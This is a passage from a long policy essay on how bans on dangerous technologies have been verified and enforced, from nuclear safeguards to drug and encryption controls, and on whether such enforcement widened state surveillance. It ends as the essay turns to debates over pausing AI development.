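With perfect measurements and no theft, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for would be zero. Real measurements have errors, which are larger in big plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA defines 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the possibility of a bomb. Accounts alone could therefore miss enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

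For this reason inspectors also monitor the material between measurements. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes cameras in spent-fuel stores and tamper-evident seals on reactor components. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to repeat the last measurement. On their visits they take samples, confirm the inventory, read the operating records and compare everything with the country's declaration. If they find serious discrepancies, the agency's Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond.

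The latest year for which the agency's full figures are at hand is 2023. The IAEA reported the following:

| Safeguards in 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,367 |
| Visits to verify material or designs | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 |
| Staff | 848 |
| Budget | €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions |

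IAEA safeguards average about ten days of inspection per site and cost a little over two euro cents for each person on Earth. Bostrom's illustrative figure for his panopticon was $140 per person. The IAEA says its core group has just over 275 inspectors, fewer than Lilienthal's board expected a single diffusion plant to need. Cameras and seals explain some of the difference, and the agency also has a more modest aim. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency describes its mission as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection", which does not require inspectors to catch everyone.

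The system's worst failure came in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. On those visits they had checked the material Iraq declared there, and the accounts were in order because they left out the secret work. The inspectors had no routine right to look in the other buildings.

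In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A country that accepts it also has to report on uranium mines, relevant research, and imports and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places that hold no nuclear material and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*, they give 24 hours' notice of such visits, or in some cases as little as two, and made 149 of them in 2019. These powers cover laboratories and workshops as well as reactors, but the monitoring is still targeted, since each place has some connection with the nuclear industry.

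The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards had it in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and allow inspection only of particular items.

Inspectors have missed other projects since Iraq. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Western intelligence agencies found a second one at Fordow, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 that inspectors had never seen. Governments also spend heavily on satellites and spies, mostly to watch other governments, so the agency's small budget understates how much monitoring the treaty relies on.

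### Chemical plants and their secrets

Chemical weapons are harder to control by tracking materials, because the chemical industry is large and some ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by sorting chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers less common ingredients, including one used in both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

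Companies declare their plants to their own governments, which pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Inspections are lighter where the chemicals are less dangerous. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice, while a Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours. Before the Covid pandemic, nearly 5,000 sites were eligible for inspection and the OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year, so an average site could expect a visit about once in twenty years. The OPCW has had about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million in recent years.

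The convention also partly solves the problem of protecting trade secrets, which Mahley thought insoluble for biology. Under "managed access", a company facing an intrusive inspection may put away papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. Inspectors may pick rooms at random. A company that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not making weapons. This works better in chemistry than it would in biology because a chemist can often test for a nerve agent without learning anything else about the plant.

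The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government that does may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and it may embarrass itself if inspectors find nothing. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW only to identify the poison, not to inspect a Russian laboratory.

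That poison, a Novichok nerve agent, was not on any of the convention's lists at the time. The convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but declarations and routine inspections are based on the lists, and members added the Novichoks only in 2019. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017. Islamic State made its own mustard gas, which inspections of declared plants could hardly have prevented. Despite these failures, members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under inspection. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

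### Listening and sniffing from outside

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so monitors can detect one from another continent. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has built most of a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, at a cost of about $130 million a year. In the full network, 170 stations measure vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low sounds in the air, and 80 collect radioactive particles, with some of those 80 also collecting radioactive gases. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves reach each station. They can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas rocks in an earthquake slide past each other. If radioactive xenon is also found downwind, the explosion was nuclear.

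The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. It may miss much smaller ones, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the blast, and American officials have accused Russia of exploiting this. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it comes into force, and several countries have prevented that by not ratifying it. The treaty also bans only explosions, so a government can still design weapons on computers, which is work that seismometers cannot detect.

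Air sampling played a similar role in enforcing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol has no international factory inspectors. Member countries report how much of these chemicals they make, buy and sell, restrict trade with countries outside the agreement, and pay into a fund that helps poorer countries convert their factories. Production was fairly easy to restrict because only a few companies made the chemicals.

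By 2010 reported production of one of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues announced that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, a sign that somebody was making it again. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues then used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models, to trace the polluted air back to its sources. They attributed about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, investigators from a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had talked to Chinese makers of insulating foam, many of whom admitted using the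 gas. The Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The scientists did not need anyone's permission to sample the air, and they learned nothing about the factories except that they were leaking. But the increase went undiscovered for six years, and roughly half of it remained untraced because much of the world has no station close enough. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which changes slowly, but detection that slow would be useless against an engineered virus.

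### Conditions on research grants

All these regimes control products, materials or events, but Joy wanted to limit research itself. The nearest precedent for that is the treatment of recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have combined from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out when the experiments could resume. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines.

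The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens, and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee to review proposals, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Nobody had to monitor biologists in general, because most of them already submitted their plans to the NIH when they applied for grants. The system required little more than the scientists' time and some safer laboratories.

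Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without the approval of his university's committee, and the NIH took away some of his funding. For private companies, which did not depend on grants, compliance was voluntary. As evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, so the strict version lasted only a few years. This episode shows that a government can delay specific research without policing what people know, at least when the researchers asked for the delay and need public money. Neither condition would hold for a terrorist or for a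 rich company that disagrees.

### When rivals let inspectors in

Arms control agreements are rare, although rivals could often save money by limiting their weapons together. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) traces this mainly to monitoring. A country has to show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. A deal is possible only if the access inspectors need to be confident is no more than the inspected country can safely allow. Otherwise, both sides will go on arming even if each would prefer not to.

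Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had a rational reason for secrecy even after it had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles. It obstructed inspectors partly because it feared they would help the United States choose targets.

Joy's rule concerns only A, because the harder it is to distinguish forbidden from legitimate work, the more inspectors have to see. Vaynman and Volpe consider both sides of the comparison in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that two features of a technology determine whether an agreement is likely. The first is how easily monitors can distinguish its military uses from its civil ones, which determines how much access they need. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which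 determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see. Nearly every weapon that countries have agreed to limit has some civil counterpart, so dual use alone does not rule out agreement. Agreement is unlikely when military and civil uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is also deeply integrated.

Nuclear material is fairly easy to police because inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and the industry is confined to a limited number of sites. Chemistry is more deeply integrated into civilian industry, but nerve agents are recognisable, and managed access lets companies tolerate more inspection than they otherwise would. Biology is also deeply integrated, and weapons work is hard to distinguish from civilian research, which fits the collapse of the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Seismometers and air samples largely avoid the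 conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets, since they reveal a violation without letting anyone into a building.

The theory is about bargains between states, whereas a government can police its own citizens without their agreement. But the comparison of A and B still partly applies. People may accept inspection of enrichment plants because few of them work in one, and object to inspection of their home computers because those also hold information about the rest of their lives.

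Domestic politics, as well as technology, can affect agreements between rivals. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a country, such as a change of leader, can make a deal possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while rivals that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspection.

### The dispute over the nuclear precedent

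In 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answered that the treaty had not worked, because five countries had the bomb when it was ratified, four more have acquired it since, and others, such as South Korea, may follow. The article credits American power for most of the restraint that did occur, because allies who trusted the United States to defend them did not need their own weapons.

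Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they evaded no inspections that they had agreed to. Israel had probably built its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed. North Korea is the only member to have left and built a bomb. South Africa made six weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991, after which inspectors checked its records and material. The treaty's failure to attract three countries is serious, but it does not show that inspectors cannot verify a ban among countries that accept one.

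Whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons depends on what would have happened without it. In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. His figure was a warning, not a careful forecast, so the gap does not measure the treaty's effect. Still, many more than nine countries have had the industry and money to build a bomb, and several, including Sweden, began work towards one and stopped.

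Alliances mattered. The United States pressed South Korea to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, and did the same to Taiwan in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with details of the work. Both governments depended on American protection and could not easily refuse. These cases support Free Beacon's point that power matters, but pressure works only if the country applying it knows about the violation. In Taiwan the decisive information came from an insider, which is roughly what Joy hoped for when he asked scientists to report violations. American guarantees also cannot explain why Sweden, a neutral country, held back from building nuclear weapons.

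The clearest failure came after inspectors had detected a violation. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, froze its reactor under an agreement with the United States in 1994, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years' warning from the inspections but failed to prevent the test. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If so, more surveillance would not have helped much, because governments lacked the will or ability to enforce the ban.

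Another objection is that nuclear inspection works but cannot be copied. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for rules and crisis communication on AI but not for enforcement. Inspectors can visit a hall of centrifuges, he writes, while AI depends on data, algorithms, talent and computing power spread across the world economy. This repeats the 1946 point about clay and iron. It is weaker for computing power than for data, algorithms and talent, as long as the most capable systems need large data centres.

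Enforcing bans by force has had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a 1981 bombing, but Iraq then expanded its secret enrichment work, which inspectors missed. The 2007 attack on Syria's reactor seems to have ended that project. In Iran, strikes interrupted the inspections. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second conflict began in February 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general told the agency's board that inspectors had been shut out of the damaged sites for almost a year and had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material there. Inspectors had just made a routine visit to the Bushehr power plant, their first inspection in Iran since February.

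The missing material includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), which blames Iran for refusing access. If enriched further, the uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the agency's latest report included too little about where the uranium might be. Before the strikes, inspectors regularly measured the stock using cameras, seals and visits to a few declared plants. The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but other governments now have to estimate the delay without those measurements.

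## When did restricting a technology widen state surveillance?

International inspectors track uranium and don't affect most people, but the United States also tried to control what people knew about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, makes all information about their design and manufacture secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who works out part of a bomb's design at home, without seeing a government document, may not publish it unless the government declassifies it. The act is among the laws closest to Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge.

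### Nuclear secrets and the people who held them

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who needed access to the secret data. Agents asked neighbours and colleagues about a scientist's friends and politics as well as his honesty. The best-known scientist to suffer from this was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In 1954, while the Atomic Energy Commission was reviewing his security clearance, the FBI tapped his telephone and told the commission about his conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended against clearing him, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy voided the decision, citing an unfair process.

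The FBI targeted these people for their link to nuclear work, yet its monitoring reached deep into their private lives. Targeting limits how many people a government watches, but not how much it learns about each of them. The FBI's search for communists also contributed to this monitoring, alongside nuclear secrecy. That search extended throughout American society in those years, and many of the people the FBI investigated knew nothing about nuclear technology.

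The government used the born-secret rule against journalists in 1979. The Progressive, a small monthly magazine, had commissioned Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy, and he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. As *U.S. v. The Progressive* recounts, the managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials decided it contained restricted data and went to court. Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing it, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes his fear that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

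The magazine asked the judge to lift the ban. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), it argued that Morland's three key concepts were already public: the bomb has separate stages, the first stage compresses the fuel in the second, and radiation carries the energy between them. In September newspapers printed the information and the government dropped the case. The article appeared in November.

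The ban lasted about six months, and the government could impose it only because the magazine had asked for a technical review. To stop a less cooperative writer in advance, officials would have had to read unpublished manuscripts. They never built a system to do this, which is one reason the born-secret rule caused less surveillance than its wording might suggest.

Secrecy did little to keep the design from governments, though it may have slowed some of them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb before the Act existed, and five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. No private group has built a nuclear weapon since Morland's article, probably because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get.

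### Background checks for biologists

Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. Congress already regulated the shipping of dangerous pathogens, and it now regulated their possession too. NIH's *USA patriot act, terrorism* summarises one of the new crimes as possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories holding any of the "select agents" on an official list to register. The list now includes the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, whose published genome had alarmed Joy and Kurzweil.

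Researchers who want to work with a select agent send the FBI their fingerprints and a form, and the FBI checks their names against official records. They must renew their approval every three years. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, or about one American in 38,000. That year it carried out 196 inspections, approved 4,210 applications for access and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally.

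In 2024, registered laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Releases include any exposure of a worker, and none made anyone ill. This is a good record, although nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the checks. Officials have also learned of at least 100 cases since 2003 in which select agents were found in unregistered places.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a researcher who worked with anthrax legitimately at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person the new system approves, since a records check can find a past conviction but not an intention. Another gap, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, is that the rules cover synthetic DNA only when it amounts to a whole genome, so someone may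 hold dangerous fragments without registering.

The harm to research is easier to measure than the gain in safety. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led a study of papers published per dollar of funding, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that every $1 million had produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and three afterwards. Her group also found that more papers appeared each year, more scientists entered the field, and research networks grew, so the rules did not shut the field down. The rules may not explain all of the fall in papers per dollar, because the government greatly increased its spending after the attacks and new laboratories take years to produce results.

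Some microbiologists feared that the rules would leave the public less safe. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder work on countermeasures, and Reynolds had said something similar about nanotechnology. But even if the microbiologists were right, the surveillance stayed within a small profession.

### Drugs, telephone records and cash

The war on drugs is much closer to the world Postrel described. People can make methamphetamine in a kitchen or grow cannabis in a cupboard, and millions want to buy them. Neither buyer nor seller has much reason to call the police, so investigators have to look for the crime themselves.

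One way is to listen to telephone calls. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, narcotics were the most serious offence under investigation in 79 per cent of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2015 and 51 per cent of those in 2025. The total rose and then fell:

| Year | Wiretaps authorised by federal and state judges |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,773 |
| 2015 | 4,148 |
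| 2020 | 2,377 |
| 2025 | 1,735 |

The number of wiretaps was slightly lower in 2025 than twenty years earlier. The need for a judge's order and the average cost, about $93,000 in 2025, discourage police from using wiretaps casually. Wiretaps still intercept many bystanders' communications. One narcotics wiretap in Massachusetts intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days, presumably including some from people who had done nothing wrong.

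Financial reporting covers far more people and does not require a judge's approval. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report to the Treasury any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and any transactions that look suspicious. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 72,000 a day in total. Officials searched the records more than 63.9 million times that year.

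The cash reports are a form of mass surveillance, because the amount alone determines whether one is filed. They have also spread without any new decision by Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) notes that the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of the reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to look at only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

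Investigators do find the records useful. FinCEN linked 47.6 per cent of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime to at least one cash or suspicious activity report. A link does not mean that the report started the investigation, and at the tax agency's criminal division, only 11.7 per cent of new investigations began with such a report.

The threshold has been much lower near the Mexican border. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered cheque-cashing and money-transfer businesses in certain areas to report cash transactions above $200, and in September it raised the figure to $1,000. Wimer (2025), writing for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes the order, says that many of these businesses' customers are working-class people without bank accounts. Some businesses won injunctions that exempt them. FinCEN has since renewed the order for parts of eight counties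 in New Mexico and Texas. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the announcement that cartels had "flooded our borders with narcotics". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that half a century of financial reporting has worked well.

The most sweeping programme was a secret one in which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ordered telephone companies, from the 1990s until 2013, to hand over records of every call from the United States to countries it associated with drugs. The records showed both numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not its content. The DEA used subpoenas that it could issue without a court's approval. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) found that neither the DEA nor the department had made a full legal analysis before starting. Between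 2008 and 2013 the DEA also collected the names of everyone who bought a certain product, reportedly banknote counters, and compared them with police databases.

Congress had given the DEA its subpoena power for drug cases, but other agencies used both sets of records an unknown number of times in investigations with no apparent connection to drugs. The department stopped the telephone collection in the summer of 2013, soon after Edward Snowden revealed similar collection by the National Security Agency. The DEA now asks for records of particular numbers. In a separate programme called Hemisphere, investigators can ask AT&T to search its records of billions of calls. The Intercept (2025) reports that the company appears to have been able to locate mobile phones and to identify the likely replacement when a suspect threw one away.

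Controlling a chokepoint can also widen surveillance. Illegal laboratories often made methamphetamine from pseudoephedrine, a common cold remedy, so in 2006 Congress put the medicine behind the pharmacy counter and required buyers to show identification and sign a logbook. Almost all the buyers recorded were treating colds. The number of small American laboratories fell sharply, but Mexican producers largely replaced them.

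Drug prohibition has not come close to eliminating the drug trade, and more than 100,000 Americans died of overdoses in each year from 2021 to 2023. Prohibition may still reduce consumption, but a ban on a technology that could cause a catastrophe would have to work much better.

### The dispute over encryption

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Licences for ordinary products usually limited the secret key to 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student tried enough of them on borrowed computers to break a message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so no one could come close to breaking a 128-bit key this way.

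In the case of encryption, the US government restricted a technology to protect surveillance it already had. Officials worried that wiretaps would become useless if criminals and foreign governments could encrypt their calls. In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but still allow police to decrypt them. Two agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a telephone could ask for both halves.

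The scheme was voluntary, and very few people bought the telephones. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around it. Each call carried a block of data that the police could use to identify which key to request, and the chip at the other end tested the block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not trace to a key. In 1997 the FBI supported making police access compulsory, and a House committee approved a bill to require it, but Congress never passed the bill.

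The export controls failed more slowly. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges. His supporters published the source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover, and people overseas scanned it into computers. American software companies complained that they were losing foreign sales, and in January 2000 the government let them export most strong encryption.

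That was three months before Wired published Joy's essay. Some of the essay's critics came from the same circles, such as Trei, who had warned two cryptography lists about it. The Extropians mailing list also shared members with the cypherpunks, who campaigned for encryption; one was Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP. These people had just watched a government demand access to private conversations and then fail to stop a piece of information from spreading, so both charges against relinquishment must have seemed obvious. But their experience was with software. Anyone who downloaded PGP had a finished product, whereas someone who downloads a virus's genome still has to make the virus.

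Strong demand and easy copying defeated the restriction on encryption before it could produce the surveillance its opponents feared. Part of the reason was that the demand came from large, respectable companies, which have a stronger lobby than drug dealers do. The long-term result has been bad for the police, who encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

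### A chemical weapons charge for a domestic assault

Powers can also spread when prosecutors find new uses for a law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered her best friend's unborn child. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb.

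Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in Bond v. United States (2014). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the government's reading would turn a law about war and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

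The Bond case supports the critics' fear that officials will stretch whatever powers a ban gives them. It is weaker evidence that a ban widens surveillance, because the treaty's inspectors played no part in it. Postal inspectors used hidden cameras to catch Bond, as they could have in any investigation of a tampered mailbox. The use of the DEA's telephone records in non-drug cases is a better warning about surveillance, since nobody outside the government knew about it and no defendant could challenge it.

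### Why some restrictions led to broader surveillance

The four restrictions differed in how many people could break them, how many wanted to, and what the government had to watch.

| Restriction | Who could break it | Demand | Who was watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrets | Mostly scientists with clearances | A few governments, occasional journalists | Scientists and their associates |
| Select agents | Mostly staff of a few hundred laboratories | Low | About 9,000 approved people |
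| Drugs | Very many small producers and sellers | Very high | Suspects, bank customers and people who telephoned certain countries |
| Encryption | Anyone with a copy of the software | High, especially among companies | Mainly exporters, though the government wanted access to everyone's calls |

Surveillance became broad where there were many small producers and strong demand. Restricting information did not by itself broaden surveillance, since few people held nuclear secrets and the FBI could investigate them individually. But it made the monitoring more political, because investigators judging whether a person will reveal a secret ask about his opinions and friends. It also led to censorship in the *Progressive* case. With encryption, the government was restricting information that many people wanted and anyone could copy, and it sought access to the whole public's conversations.

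Four selected cases cannot prove that these features caused the surveillance. They all come from one country, which had courts and a free press throughout, and they include drugs and encryption because people remember them as examples of intrusive policing. The Cold War, the attacks of September 2001 and cheaper computers would have increased surveillance anyway. The sample may also understate how often restrictions widen surveillance, since the DEA kept its collection of telephone records secret for two decades and other agencies may have hidden similar programs that enforced restrictions that look harmless.

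If the pattern holds, the surveillance needed to enforce relinquishment would depend on why people broke the ban. Postrel expected many to break it to live longer or cure someone they loved. These people would be customers, and a government could end up tracking their money and calls as it does for drugs. Someone who wanted to release a plague would have no customers and might make only one batch, which would leave little trace in financial reports or telephone records. The methods that watch the most people would therefore probably be least useful against the violator Joy feared most.

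## Why did the charge return against AI pause proposals?

In March 2023 people worried about AI began calling for a halt to training more powerful systems, and within months critics were warning that such a halt could end in a police state. In one respect they had a harder case to make than Joy's critics had, because nobody could train the most capable AI of 2023 in a garage. Training took thousands of specialised chips in a large building. The critics therefore argued mostly about what enforcement would require later, once training had become cheap.

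The first proposal was modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, and for regulators to track large pools of computing power. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

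Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an article for Time later that month, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system and lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

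The airstrikes dominated the discussion that followed. One reader objected that bombing countries that had never signed a treaty could not count as enforcing it. Another replied that a country that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention would also expect retaliation, possibly including force. The convention's history suggests otherwise, since the Soviet Union violated it for years and other governments never used force in response. Another reader raised a better precedent, Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria. Neither strike started a war, but Israel was attacking countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China, which has them, would carry a greater risk of war.

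The falling cap matters more to the surveillance argument than the bombs do. Tracking chips in large clusters is targeted monitoring, but a cap that keeps falling will eventually apply to smaller computers, which far more people own.

### The objection before there was a proposal

The legal scholar John McGinnis had already applied Joy's idea of relinquishment to AI, and rejected it, in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that competing states would never give up a technology so useful in war, and that if the United States did so alone, rogue nations would have more reason to pursue it. He thought international institutions could not even verify a ban on nuclear weapons, and that a ban on AI would be far harder to verify because there are many routes to AI and a researcher could work "in a garage". He called verification of a global treaty a "nonstarter", and doubted that a country could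 enforce a ban even on its own residents.

McGinnis treated the Hippocratic oath for scientists as Joy's main idea for enforcing relinquishment. He expected many scientists to refuse the oath because they did not share Joy's fears. He also expected governments to stop others from keeping it and industry to pay them to break it, and he thought even those who wanted to comply could not predict which discoveries would advance AI. These are good reasons to doubt an oath, but they do not address Joy's call for inspections on an unprecedented scale. McGinnis argued that a ban would fail, but he did not claim that it would lead to tyranny. He proposed that the government instead fund research on AI that would not harm people, through grants like those of the National Institutes of Health.

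In a footnote to his essay, McGinnis also cited the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as considering relinquishment infeasible. Yudkowsky, who had cofounded the institute in 2000, wrote the document McGinnis cited. He had therefore once shared the view that relinquishment was infeasible, though he went on to make the most drastic proposal of 2023. Among other changes in the intervening years, AI development had come to require larger computers, which enforcers could look for.

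Participants in an earlier online discussion had worried instead about secret government projects. One wrote that surveillance would have to be good enough to stop the most powerful governments from secretly developing something that might eventually need only a few programmers in a few rooms. Another agreed that this was a problem, and a harder one than verifying nuclear agreements. They mentioned lie detection as a suggested remedy, though it was unclear whether governments would tolerate it. Surveillance of the public would not detect such projects, just as it would not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

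### Barnett's argument from falling costs

The fullest case that a pause could require a police state came out of a September 2023 debate hosted by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

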